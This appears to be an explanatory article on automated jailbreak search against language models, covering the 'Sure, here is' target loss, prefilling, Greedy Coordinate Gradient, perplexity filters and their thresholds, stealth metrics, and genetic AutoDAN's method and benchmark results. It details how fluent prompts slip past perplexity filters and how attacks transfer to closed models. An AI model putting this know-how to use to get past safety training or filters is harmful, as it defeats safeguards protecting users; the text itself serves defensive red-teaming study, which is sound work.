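# Stealthy automated jailbreak prompts and the choice of target continuation

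## How jailbreak prompts are found by search

A jailbreak prompt is an input that leads a safety-trained language model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. People wrote the first ones by hand, mostly by setting up a scenario that misled the model. Since 2023, researchers have largely used search programs instead. Some of these programs, including two separate methods named AutoDAN, are also designed to keep the prompt fluent so that simple filters do not flag it.

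As they search, most of the programs measure how likely the answer is to open with a text the attacker picked beforehand, called the target continuation, rather than how harmful the answer is. The target continuation is usually an agreeing phrase such as "Sure, here is". Attackers search for an opening, even though they want the whole answer, because of how models write and how they learn to refuse.

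### Why the first words matter so much

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, or punctuation marks. It uses all the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, so each token in an answer affects the probabilities of all later ones. In a chat product, the text also includes the developer's standing instructions before the user's message and a marker after it for the start of the answer.

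A base model, trained only on large amounts of text, will often comply with a harmful request. Developers then train it on example answers and on ratings of its own answers until it refuses such requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) examined what this safety training changes. They gave 330 harmful instructions to two small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

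These stock phrases make harmful answers less likely even in models without safety training. Qi and colleagues forced the answers of the Llama and Gemma base models to begin with a refusal phrase. Without a forced opening, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. With one, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For Gemma it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. A base model has already learned from ordinary text that help seldom follows "I cannot". Safety training can exploit this by making a few opening words more likely while barely changing the rest of the model's behaviour. That seems to be what happened. When Qi and colleagues compared the safety-trained models with their base versions on harmful answers, token by token, the predictions differed most at the first few tokens.

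Their explanation is that nothing in the training teaches the model to refuse once it has started to help. People who write example answers do not naturally write one that starts to help and then breaks off to refuse. Later, when the model is rewarded for its own answers, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it gets no practice at recovering from one.

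The weakness is clearest under prefilling, where the user writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. When Qi and colleagues prefilled the safety-trained models with the opening tokens of harmful answers, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this, and in 2024 Anthropic's interface for Claude also allowed prefilling.

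Llama-2 and the first Gemma are old and small, but later work describes the same pattern. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) treats the first tokens of a refusal as a state indicator that steers the rest of the answer. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) cites a finding that the first refusal token usually falls within the first 20 tokens of output, and concludes that most current safety training still relies too heavily on those early tokens.

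Someone who can only type a prompt cannot prefill the model's response, but they can search for a prompt that makes the model likely to produce the agreeing words on its own.

### The target loss

To search for such a prompt, a program needs a number that tells it whether one candidate is better than another. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, supplied the one that most later methods use. Write *x* for the prompt and *y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*ₙ for the tokens of the target continuation. The probability that the model produces exactly this text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones already in place:

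P(*y*₁ … *y*ₙ | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₙ₋₁)

The target loss is the negative logarithm of this product:

L(*x*) = −log P(*y*₁ … *y*ₙ | *x*)

A more likely target continuation has a lower loss, and one with probability 1 has a loss of zero. The logarithm turns the product of the token probabilities into a sum, so each token adds its own term to the loss.

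Suppose the request is for a bread recipe and the target continuation is "Sure, here", which is three tokens if the comma counts as one. If the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, their product is 0.486. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that product, about 0.72, of which the first token contributes 0.51. A model that is very likely to refuse might instead give "Sure" a probability of 0.001. With the other two probabilities unchanged, the loss is then about 7.1, nearly all of it from the first token. A search that reduces the loss from 7.1 to 0.72 turns a near-certain refusal into a response that begins with "Sure, here" about half the time. Lengthening the target can never lower the loss, because each added token multiplies the probability by at most one.

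*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as finding a prompt that makes the model give an answer a judge labels harmful. The judge is whatever rule or model makes that decision. Its yes or no on a finished answer gives a search program very little to go on, since a prompt that almost worked and a hopeless one both get a "no". The target loss gives the program more to go on because it changes a little with nearly every change to the prompt.

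Zou and colleagues also considered using a complete harmful text as the target. They rejected it because many other answers would serve the attacker, some of them more likely than the one prescribed, and because a full text fits only one request, while they wanted a prompt that worked for many. Targeting only the first token is too loose, since a prompt that dropped the original request and asked for a joke would also make "Sure" likely. They compromised on the affirmative target, an agreeing opening that repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is a recipe for bread" in the bread example. They assumed that a model that began this way would go on to fulfil the request, but the loss doesn't measure whether it does.

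### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Developers test their models by attacking them before release, a practice called red teaming. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) point out in *HarmBench* that people working by hand cannot explore the full range of situations a model might encounter. A program can cover more of them, and it can attack many models with the same requests, which makes the results comparable. Developers can also train a model against the prompts the program finds.

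Zou and colleagues introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) in 2023, and it has been the usual baseline since. GCG leaves the user's request untouched and appends a suffix, a short run of tokens that the program may change. Trying every possible replacement at every position would take far too long, so GCG uses the gradient of the target loss to roughly estimate how each swap would change the loss. It then draws a random sample from the promising swaps, calculates the true loss for each, keeps the best one and repeats the process. The procedure doesn't reward readable text, so the suffix usually ends up as gibberish with high perplexity (a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model).

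GCG worked much better than earlier methods. In one test, Zou and colleagues searched for prompts that would make the model produce an exact harmful string, and counted only that string as a success. GCG succeeded for 88% of the strings on Vicuna-7B and 57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt, the best earlier method. In another test, they searched for one suffix that would work across 25 harmful requests, then tried it on 100 new ones, counting any reasonable attempt to comply as a success. The suffix worked on 98% of the new requests with Vicuna and 84% with Llama-2. GCG needs a lot of computing time, which Mazeika and colleagues put at about 20 minutes per prompt on a model with 7 billion parameters.

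Computing a gradient requires access to the model's parameters, which researchers call white-box access. Genetic algorithms and random search try out changes and compare scores, so they can run on the model's output probabilities alone, and a few commercial services have exposed some of those. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the answers. The attacker can then have a second language model write and revise prompts, or can run the search on an open-weight model and send the result to the closed one, which is called transfer. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes that transfer is the only way a gradient-optimised suffix can reach closed frontier models.

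Zou and colleagues tested whether their suffixes transferred to commercial models of 2023, using 388 requests and counting a success if any of several suffixes worked. The success rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4, 66.0% on PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude 2. Without a suffix, it did not exceed 8% on any of the four. During the first half of the search, transfer improved as the target loss on the open models fell. After that, the loss levelled off and transfer got worse, and Zou and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that the suffix was overfitting to the models used in the search.

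If an attack found on an undefended model fails against a defended one, that is weak evidence that the defended model is safe. Chao and colleagues treat such transferred attacks as a lower bound on the worst case, because an attacker who tailors the search to the defence may do better.

### The requests that researchers test with

The standard result of such an experiment is an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack succeeds under a stated rule. The rate depends on the requests as well as the attack, and most experiments use one of two collections of requests.

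AdvBench came with GCG and originally held 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful requests, on themes from profanity to cybercrime. According to the survey *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), later versions have 574 strings and 520 requests, so papers report different sizes for it.

A language model wrote AdvBench's 520 requests, and many of them are near-duplicates. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that 24 ask for bomb-making instructions. They also found oddly worded requests that make little sense as tasks. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, compared every request with every other. At a strict similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% had a near-duplicate. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A suffix that works on one bomb request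 will probably work on the next, so results on all 520 carry much less information than results on 520 distinct requests would. Many of the answers would also be of little use to an attacker. One of HarmBench's makers spent ten minutes with a search engine on each of 20 sampled requests and could fulfil half of them.

HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues built partly in response, has 510 hand-curated behaviours, 400 in text and 110 with an image. A hundred of the text behaviours come with a background document, and none of the 20 sampled from these could be completed in the same search-engine test. HarmBench is also repetitive, though far less so. Golchin and Wetter found that 16% of it had a near-duplicate at the 0.85 threshold.

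AdvBench is still in use. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) uses a 50-request subset for most of its main experiments and the full 520 requests for wider coverage. The affirmative target has also become standard. JailbreakBench, a set of 100 requests that Chao and colleagues drew partly from AdvBench and HarmBench, pairs each request with a prewritten affirmative opening.

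### Bare models and deployed systems

Nearly all of the search experiments attack a model on its own, without other safeguards around it. The systems that companies run in 2026 have more layers of protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists blocking safeguards and monitoring in addition to the model's own alignment. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two versions, Fable for the public and Mythos for vetted users. Its June launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), explains that a different model answers Fable queries on some risky topics, and that these safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions. Some of them are lifted in Mythos. The September successors, announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), keep the two versions, and their *System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the classifiers also block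 some harmless uses.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a layer works at Anthropic. An earlier design classified the prompt and the answer separately, and attackers got past it by making each look innocent on its own. The newer design reads the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing. A first stage, which uses the model's internal activations and takes little compute, screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage that takes more. The system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. In over 1,700 hours of red teaming, no attack drew answers to all eight test questions in the detail an unguarded model would give. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that such classifiers can be beaten, but they are still a separate obstacle for attackers.

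The target loss does not account for the classifier. A suffix can make "Sure, here is" almost certain on the bare model and still fail against a guarded one, because the classifier stops the exchange a few sentences later. The tests also differ in scope, since Cunningham and colleagues asked only about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which make up a small part of AdvBench. An 84% success rate on Llama-2 therefore reflects Llama-2's safety training and does not directly estimate how often the same search would succeed against a guarded product.

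## What makes a jailbreak prompt stealthy

A person can easily spot a GCG suffix, and so can a simple program that checks the prompt before the model answers. A stealthy prompt is hard to tell from ordinary input, but researchers disagree about who or what it should be able to get past. A prompt that gets past one detector can be obvious to another.

The usual measure of stealth is perplexity. According to *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), perplexity filters are so well established that low perplexity has become a de facto requirement for attacks.

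### How perplexity works

Perplexity uses the same kind of token probabilities as the target loss, but it applies them to the prompt instead of the answer. For a text *x* of *t* tokens, a scoring model supplies the probability of each token given the ones before it, and

PPL(*x*) = exp( −(1/*t*) × [log P(*x*₁) + log P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + … + log P(*x*ₜ | *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁)] )

The term in brackets is the log-probability of the whole text. Dividing by *t* gives an average per token, so a text does not score high just for being long, and the exponential undoes the logarithm. If four tokens each have a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10, the same as if every token were one of ten equally likely options. If one of the four probabilities falls to 1/10,000, their product drops from 1/10⁴ to 1/10⁷, and the perplexity rises to 10^(7/4), or about 56.

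One odd token can greatly change the score of a short text. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports scores from GPT-2, a small, older model that many researchers use for this purpose. "This film is good" scores 137 and "This film is bad" scores 237. Misspelling "good" as "goodd" raises the first sentence's score to 1,045, although the meaning is the same.

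Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a text, so one unlikely token has little effect on the score of a long text. If one token has probability 1/10,000 and 39 others each have probability 1/10, the perplexity is only about 12. Some filters therefore score a text in short windows, for example of ten tokens each, and use the highest score. In this example, a ten-token window containing the unlikely token scores about 20, however long the rest of the message is.

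### Setting the threshold

A perplexity filter blocks every message that scores above a threshold. The builder's choice of threshold determines how many attacks get through and how many ordinary messages the filter blocks by mistake.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, looked for the perplexity threshold that best separated attacks from other prompts. They generated 1,407 prompts by running GCG on Vicuna-7B, added 79 hand-written jailbreak prompts and about 175,000 ordinary ones, and measured the perplexity of each with GPT-2. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. Using a measure that penalises a missed attack more than a false alarm, they found that the best threshold was 997.

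Even that threshold worked poorly on its own, because some ordinary prompts had ten times the perplexity of the attacks. Many of these were single words or short phrases, and high perplexity was especially common in prompts with code, mathematics, misspellings or words from other languages. GCG prompts are longer, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on perplexity and length together. On test prompts, it caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks but missed all 23 hand-written attacks, whose perplexity was no different from that of normal text.

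Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set their perplexity filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request, so that these harmful requests would always pass without a suffix. They tested whole-prompt and ten-token-window versions of the filter on five chat models, using each model to score its own input. At most 1% of GCG prompts got past the whole-prompt filter, and none got past the windowed one.

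When Jain and colleagues ran the filters on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, the whole-prompt filter wrongly blocked 6.3% of them on average and the windowed filter 8.9%. The rate varied widely with the scoring model. The windowed filter blocked 16% with Guanaco and 2.5% with ChatGLM. Jain and colleagues called the filter "heavy-handed" and thought that losing about one ordinary message in ten would be untenable. They thought it would be more useful to send high-scoring messages on to other defences than to discard them. For comparison, *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard, a classifier that looks for harmful content, wrongly blocks 1.37% of AlpacaEval.

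A filter can have a much lower error rate if it only has to catch GCG. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the documentation for a filter in its NeMo Guardrails software, describes a threshold of 1,845.65, the second-lowest score among 50 GCG-style prompts. The filter examines messages of more than 20 words and scores the beginning and the end separately. It catches 49 of the 50 attacks and wrongly blocks 0.04% of a comparison set. At that rate, it would wrongly block 400 of a million ordinary messages, compared with 63,000 for the whole-prompt filter of Jain and colleagues.

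The 49 out of 50 result is weak evidence, however, because NVIDIA chose the threshold using those same 50 prompts. The 0.04% false positive rate may not carry over to other traffic either. NVIDIA intends the filter for English only and warns of significantly more false positives on other languages and on code. A programmer who pastes in an error log, or a customer who writes in Finnish, is more likely to trigger the filter than the 0.04% suggests.

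### Attacks that take the filter into account

These results leave open what happens when an attacker tries to keep perplexity low. Jain and colleagues tried the obvious change. They gave GCG a combined objective, a weighted sum of the target loss and the log-perplexity of the prompt:

L = (1 − α) × L(target) + α × L(perplexity)

GCG could not easily find suffixes that both jailbroke the model and kept perplexity low. With the weight on perplexity, α, set to 0.1, the prompts nearly always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. With a higher weight, the attack stopped working. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 helped the attacker somewhat, giving an average success rate of 52%, with 32% of the prompts passing the windowed filter.

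The unreadable prompts were a limit of GCG's search method. The hand-written prompts in Alon and Kamfonas's test were already fluent, and the two AutoDAN methods aimed to generate fluent prompts automatically. Later tests have mostly confirmed that a perplexity filter's success depends on the attack being unreadable. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers a related attack, in which someone plants instructions in material the model will retrieve, such as an email. A perplexity filter worked extremely well against a search method that produced unreadable text but poorly against one that produced readable text. In *SoK* (2025), a survey of protective filters, Wang, Ji and colleagues also consider perplexity filters useful only against GCG-type attacks.

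The most one-sided result comes from Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*. They collected 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources, ran them on six open-weight models and applied a windowed perplexity filter at five thresholds. Perplexity did not trigger the filter in any of the 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. These records are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the same 100 prompts recur for every model and threshold. Pratap and colleagues also defined the prompts they wanted partly by their ordinary perplexity, so a result near zero was almost inevitable. They did not run the filter on ordinary messages, so the strictness of its thresholds is unknown. The study does show that such prompts circulate publicly and that some of them work on 2026 models.

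A stricter threshold would not fix the filter. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that BEAST, another automated attack, raised the average perplexity of the text in only 9 of 21 cases. Perplexity varied so much between texts that any threshold would have let many attacks through or blocked many harmless texts. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* tries to identify the individual tokens that belong to an attack, which is more precise than flagging windows. This helps locate a strange passage in a long prompt, but a fully fluent prompt has no such passage.

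### Five things that researchers call stealth

In papers on jailbreaks, "stealthy" can mean that a prompt is fluent, makes sense, stays close to the original request, passes a content classifier, or looks innocent to a person. A prompt often has some of these properties but not others.

Suppose a bakery runs a chatbot that must never reveal the recipe for its house loaf, and a customer types, "Please tell me the secret recipe for your house loaf." The sentence makes sense and is fluent enough to pass a perplexity filter. But it asks directly for the recipe, so a classifier built to catch such requests should flag it, and any staff member who read the chat log would know what the customer wanted.

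Low perplexity does not guarantee that a text means anything. If the customer types the word "loaf" fifty times, the perplexity will probably be low, because after the first few repetitions the next one is easy to predict. GCG starts its search from a placeholder suffix of twenty exclamation marks, and Alon and Kamfonas found that prompts that still had this placeholder scored below 18, far under any threshold they considered. Conversely, a message from a hurried customer who misspells every other word makes sense but has high perplexity.

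An attacker also needs the prompt to stay close to the original request, so that it still asks for the same thing. "What time do you open on Sunday?" is fluent and sensible, and neither a classifier nor a person would object to it, but it will not get anyone the recipe. GCG does very well on closeness because it keeps the request word for word, but it adds gibberish to it.

The idea of a stealthy attack comes from research on image classifiers, where an attacker changes the pixels so slightly that the picture still looks normal to people. Jain and colleagues doubt that this idea carries over to language models. They argue that people do not check what users send to a model, so there is little value in hiding an attack from human readers. Their argument is fair for the moment when a message arrives, but weaker where staff later review suspicious conversations. Jain and colleagues themselves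 suggest using perplexity in campaigns to identify malicious users.

#### Classifiers and people

A content classifier responds to what a text asks for or describes, and fluency does little to prevent detection. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) measured perplexity and classifier detection for prompts from several automated methods. Prompts from AmpleGCG, which appends suffixes, had average perplexities of 40 to 43 under GPT-2, well below those of the AutoDAN prompts. Yet Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier for malicious prompts, flagged all of the AmpleGCG prompts and only 72% to 98% of the AutoDAN ones, so the method with lower perplexity was worse at evading the classifier.

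The classifier comes in two sizes, and on one set of prompts in the same study, the smaller version flagged 44% and the larger flagged 90%. A claim that a prompt evades "the classifier" therefore means little unless it gives the classifier's name and version.

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that content filters catch many attacks that work on a model without them. Filters can also block harmless prompts, such as a history question that contains the word "bomb". When a model has a guardrail, Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if the exchange passes the guardrail and the answer is harmful.

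Tests with human readers are less common. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports one on a related problem, text manipulated to get higher scores from an AI judge. Sixteen annotators who knew the possible attacks looked for signs of manipulation. They caught 95% to 100% of the attacks that inserted a stock phrase and about half of those that simply made the answer longer. The subtlest attack changed the instructions given to the model that wrote the text. Annotators flagged 14% of those answers as manipulated, barely more than the 12% of untouched answers they flagged.

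That last comparison tests whether text looks innocent better than any perplexity score does, because it includes the readers' false alarms. Its results aren't direct evidence about jailbreak prompts, though. A reader who finds nothing odd in a jailbreak prompt's style may still notice that it asks for something dangerous.

### Two attempts to score stealth in 2026

Hossain and colleagues propose a score, OPTIMUS, that leaves perplexity out. It combines two quantities between 0 and 1. The similarity *S* compares the jailbreak prompt with the original request, using a model that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The apparent harm *H* is the probability, according to a general-purpose language classifier, that the prompt is unsafe. The core of the score is the harmonic mean of *S* and 1 − *H*:

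2*S*(1 − *H*) / (*S* + 1 − *H*)

A harmonic mean is high only if both of its parts are. In the bakery example, with invented values, the open request for the recipe is too blatant and might have *S* = 1 and *H* = 0.9, which gives 0.18. The question about Sunday opening hours no longer asks for the recipe and might have *S* = 0.1 and *H* = 0.05, which also gives 0.18. A prompt with *S* = 0.57 and *H* = 0.43 gets 0.57. Two further factors reduce the score of prompts that are too similar to the request or look too harmless. With these included, the score is highest at about *S* = 0.57 and *H* = 0.43.

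The score reflects a real tension, since a prompt has to keep the request while hiding it. But where the score peaks depends partly on constants that the user can set in the two extra factors, so the peak is not a natural boundary between stealthy and obvious prompts. The score also ignores the model's answer, so a prompt could get the highest score and the model could still refuse it every time.

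*Evolving Jailbreaks* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the perplexity of the model's answer rather than that of the prompt. It treats a low value as a sign that the model processed the malicious prompt fluently, "suggesting a stealthy and successful jailbreak". This inference is weak. A polite refusal is also fluent, so a low value does not distinguish success from failure, and the paper needs a separate measure of attack success. Nor does a fluent answer show whether a filter would flag the prompt. The attacks studied use inputs that people often cannot read at all, which is far from the usual meaning of stealth. Because the measure describes the output, it is not comparable with the prompt perplexities in other papers.

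### What a low perplexity score establishes

A low perplexity score for a prompt shows that its tokens are predictable, on average, under one scoring model. The prompt will therefore pass a filter that uses the same model, the same averaging method and a threshold above that score, but it may not pass a different filter. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* points out that perplexities from different models are not comparable. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) notes that attack papers typically compute the score with the model under attack, while defence papers more often use one separate model throughout. *LatentBreak* (2025) adds that models differ in how well they pick up a local rise in perplexity. A prompt with a low average in an attack paper may therefore still score high in one window of another filter.

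Low perplexity can even make a prompt easier to detect. A second test in NVIDIA's software divides a message's length by its perplexity and flags the message if the result is too high, which happens when a message is long and very fluent. In NVIDIA's data, the median result was 47 for jailbreak prompts and 2.4 for other messages, presumably because the jailbreak prompts were often long and fluent. At the default threshold, the test detects only 31% of the jailbreak prompts and wrongly flags 7.4% of the other messages.

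A stealthy prompt does not necessarily work. Pratap and colleagues tested 100 fluent prompts on six models with no filter in place. Four models refused all 100, one complied with 24, and one complied with 56. All six received the same text, so its perplexity under any given scoring model was the same in every case.

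## How AutoDAN writes fluent jailbreak prompts

Two separate methods from 2023 share the name AutoDAN, taken from "Do Anything Now" (DAN), a family of hand-written prompts that ask a model to play an assistant without restrictions. Both search for readable prompts that make an affirmative target likely. The first, here called genetic AutoDAN (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023; later at ICLR 2024), starts from a DAN prompt that already reads well and improves it with a genetic algorithm. The second, here called gradient AutoDAN (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; later at COLM 2024), writes a prompt from scratch, one token at a time, using gradients.

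### Evolving a hand-written prompt

A genetic algorithm scores a population of candidates and builds the next generation mostly from those that score well. In genetic AutoDAN, the candidates are jailbreak prompts. To create a varied initial population, the program has GPT-4 reword the original DAN prompt many times without changing its length. It then combines each version with the same harmful request and computes the target loss. A prompt's fitness is the negative of this loss, so the fittest prompt is the one that makes the target continuation most likely.

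The best tenth of the population passes into the next generation unchanged, which means the lowest loss found so far can never get worse. For the remaining places, the program draws parent prompts at random, with odds that depend on their losses:

share of prompt *i* = e^(−L*ᵢ*) / (e^(−L₁) + e^(−L₂) + … + e^(−Lₙ))

Three prompts with losses of 1, 2 and 3 have e^(−L) values of 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050. These add up to 0.553, so the prompts' chances of being chosen as a parent are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Even the weakest prompt is sometimes chosen, so its sentences stay available for later combinations. Since e^(−L) is the probability of the target continuation, a prompt that makes "Sure, here is" twice as likely becomes a parent twice as often. A prompt with a loss of 0.72 would be chosen about 600 times as often as one with a loss of 7.1.

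The program then pairs up the parents and, half the time, swaps sentences between them at several points. Suppose two versions of a letter to a bakery each contain a greeting, a question about rye bread and a thank-you. A child might take the greeting from one and the rest from the other. It would probably still read as a letter, since both versions come from the same original. GPT-4 also rewords about one in a hundred of the children again.

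Between these rounds of sentence swapping, the program works on single words. It skips very common words and proper nouns. For each remaining word, it calculates the average fitness of all the prompts that contain it, then averages that with the word's previous score. For example, if "crusty" appears in two prompts with fitness −1 and −2, its average is −1.5, and if its previous score was −2.5, its new score is −2. Including the previous score makes the scores steadier, because fitness can vary from round to round. High-scoring words then replace near-synonyms in other prompts. The scores are crude because a word scores well if it appears in good prompts, whether or not it helped.

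Liu and colleagues call the full method AutoDAN-HGA (hierarchical genetic algorithm) and the version without word scores AutoDAN-GA. In the example they plot, AutoDAN-GA's loss soon stopped falling, while AutoDAN-HGA's continued to fall.

Genetic AutoDAN's prompts stay fluent because the search starts from readable text and most of its changes keep the text readable. The fitness function has no term for readability. GCG can put any token in any position, whereas genetic AutoDAN moves whole sentences, replaces words with near-synonyms and uses a language model to paraphrase. The search needs the model's output probabilities to compute the target loss, but it never computes a gradient.

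The target loss guides the search, but the program decides when to stop by checking the model's answer for phrases from a fixed list, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". If it finds none, it stops and returns the prompt with the best fitness. Otherwise it continues for up to 100 rounds. An answer can pass this compliance test even if it doesn't contain the target continuation or is off topic.

### What genetic AutoDAN achieved in 2023

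Liu and colleagues tested the method on all 520 AdvBench requests against three small open-weight models, Vicuna-7B, Guanaco-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They searched for a separate prompt for each request and measured success in two ways. The keyword rate counts an answer as a success if it contains no phrase from the refusal list. For the content check, GPT-4 decides from the request and the answer whether the answer is "essentially answering the question rather than refusing". GPT-4 does not have to judge whether the answer is harmful or correct.

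| Success rate (%) | Vicuna: keyword | Vicuna: content | Guanaco: keyword | Guanaco: content | Llama-2: keyword | Llama-2: content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written DAN prompt | 34.2 | 33.9 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| GCG | 97.1 | 87.5 | 98.1 | 97.5 | 45.4 | 43.1 |
| AutoDAN-GA | 97.3 | 95.0 | 98.3 | 94.6 | 56.2 | 58.5 |
| AutoDAN-HGA | 97.7 | 91.7 | 98.5 | 93.7 | 60.8 | 65.6 |

GCG already got past nearly every refusal on Vicuna and Guanaco, which left little to improve. On Guanaco, it also did better than genetic AutoDAN on the content check. Llama-2 was much harder to jailbreak, and the full method reached a keyword rate of 61% on it, compared with 45% for GCG.

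The difference in perplexity is far larger. Measured with GPT-2, the full method's prompts for Llama-2 averaged 54, while GCG's averaged 1,028. The hand-written prompt scored 23, so evolution made the text somewhat less fluent. Most of that loss occurred without word scores, since AutoDAN-GA, which doesn't use them, already averaged 40 for Llama-2.

#### Reading the two success rates

AutoDAN's search stops as soon as it finds no refusal phrase in the response, and the keyword rate is also based on checking for refusal phrases. Any attack with this stopping rule will therefore tend to score well on that measure. The comparison with GCG is still fair in this respect, because Liu and colleagues gave GCG the same early stop.

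The list can also miss successes. It contains words like "illegal" and "unethical", so an answer that helps fully and then adds a warning with one of those words counts as a refusal. That could explain why the content check on Llama-2 gave a higher rate than the keyword list.

Liu and colleagues checked the two measures against human judgement by having five people read Llama-2's answers to 50 requests under GCG and taking the majority view. GPT-4 agreed with the majority on 90% of the answers, and the keyword list agreed on 76%. The majority counted seven answers (14%) as successes, while GPT-4 counted twelve (24%). GPT-4 and the majority disagreed on only five answers, so all five must be ones that GPT-4 counted as successes and the majority did not.

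The keyword list was less accurate than its success rate suggests. It also found 14%, the same as the human figure, but it disagreed with the people on twelve of the fifty answers. Since the totals match, it must have wrongly counted six answers as successes and six as failures, so the people agreed with only one of its seven successes. Fifty answers from one model under one attack are a small sample, but they show that a keyword list can give the right overall rate while mostly flagging the wrong answers.

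#### A stronger search with a lower content score

Adding word scores gives the search more ways to lower the target loss, but both success rates rose only on Llama-2, the keyword rate by 4.6 percentage points and the content-check rate by 7.1. On Vicuna, the keyword rate rose from 97.3% to 97.7%, while the content-check rate fell from 95.0% to 91.7%. On Guanaco, the keyword rate rose by 0.2 points and the content-check rate fell by 1.0.

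This pattern is consistent with a search that is better at producing agreeing openings but sometimes produces answers with less content, though the evidence is weak. Vicuna gained two requests on the keyword test and lost 17 on the content check, while Guanaco gained one and lost five. If the 520 requests were independent, chance alone would commonly produce differences of about 1.5 points in these two models' content scores. Guanaco's drop is smaller than that, and Vicuna's is about twice that. AdvBench's many near-duplicates make the real uncertainty harder to estimate, and the paper reports a single figure for each method, without repeated runs. GPT-4 also disagreed with the human readers on one answer in ten, a rate three times the size of Vicuna's drop.

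The Llama-2 result is the largest of the three and is in the opposite direction from the other two. When a model refuses often, a stronger search can turn refusals into answers, so both measures can rise together. Vicuna and Guanaco had almost no refusals left to overcome.

#### Where the improvement came from

Liu and colleagues also ran an ablation, adding the method's parts one at a time. They began with a genetic search that mutated prompts by simple synonym replacement. It started from an ordinary instruction, similar in length to the DAN prompt, that told the model to be an assistant that responds to every query. This reached a keyword rate of 27.3% on Llama-2. Starting from the DAN prompt instead raised the rate to 41.5%, rewording by GPT-4 raised it to 56.2%, and the word scores raised it to 60.8%.

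The hierarchical design that gives the full method its name contributed the least, 4.6 points. The hand-written starting prompt and the language model's rewording each added about 14 points. The starting prompt, DAN, worked on only 2.3% of requests on its own, so it was useful mainly as material for the search.

Each addition also made the attack slightly faster, even though calls to GPT-4 take time, because a better search meets the stopping rule sooner. The average time per request fell from 838 seconds for the simplest version to 715 for the full one, compared with 922 for GCG.

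#### Prompts that work on other models and requests

Prompts evolved on one model often worked on another. Those evolved on Llama-2 had a keyword rate of 72.9% on Vicuna and 73.1% on Guanaco, compared with 13.7% and 11.5% for GCG's prompts. But only 6.4% of the prompts evolved on Vicuna or Guanaco worked on Llama-2. The hand-written prompt worked on around 35% of requests on Vicuna and Guanaco without any search, so the fair baseline for transfer between those models is that rate, which evolution roughly doubled.

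AutoDAN prompts evolved on Llama-2 succeeded on 65.8% of requests with the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, compared with 16.5% for GCG. With the June version of GPT-4, they succeeded on less than 1%. Zou and colleagues reported a much higher rate for GCG on GPT-3.5, but the two results are compatible because the methods differed. Zou and colleagues tried several suffixes and searched across several models and requests at once, whereas Liu and colleagues gave GCG one model and one request at a time.

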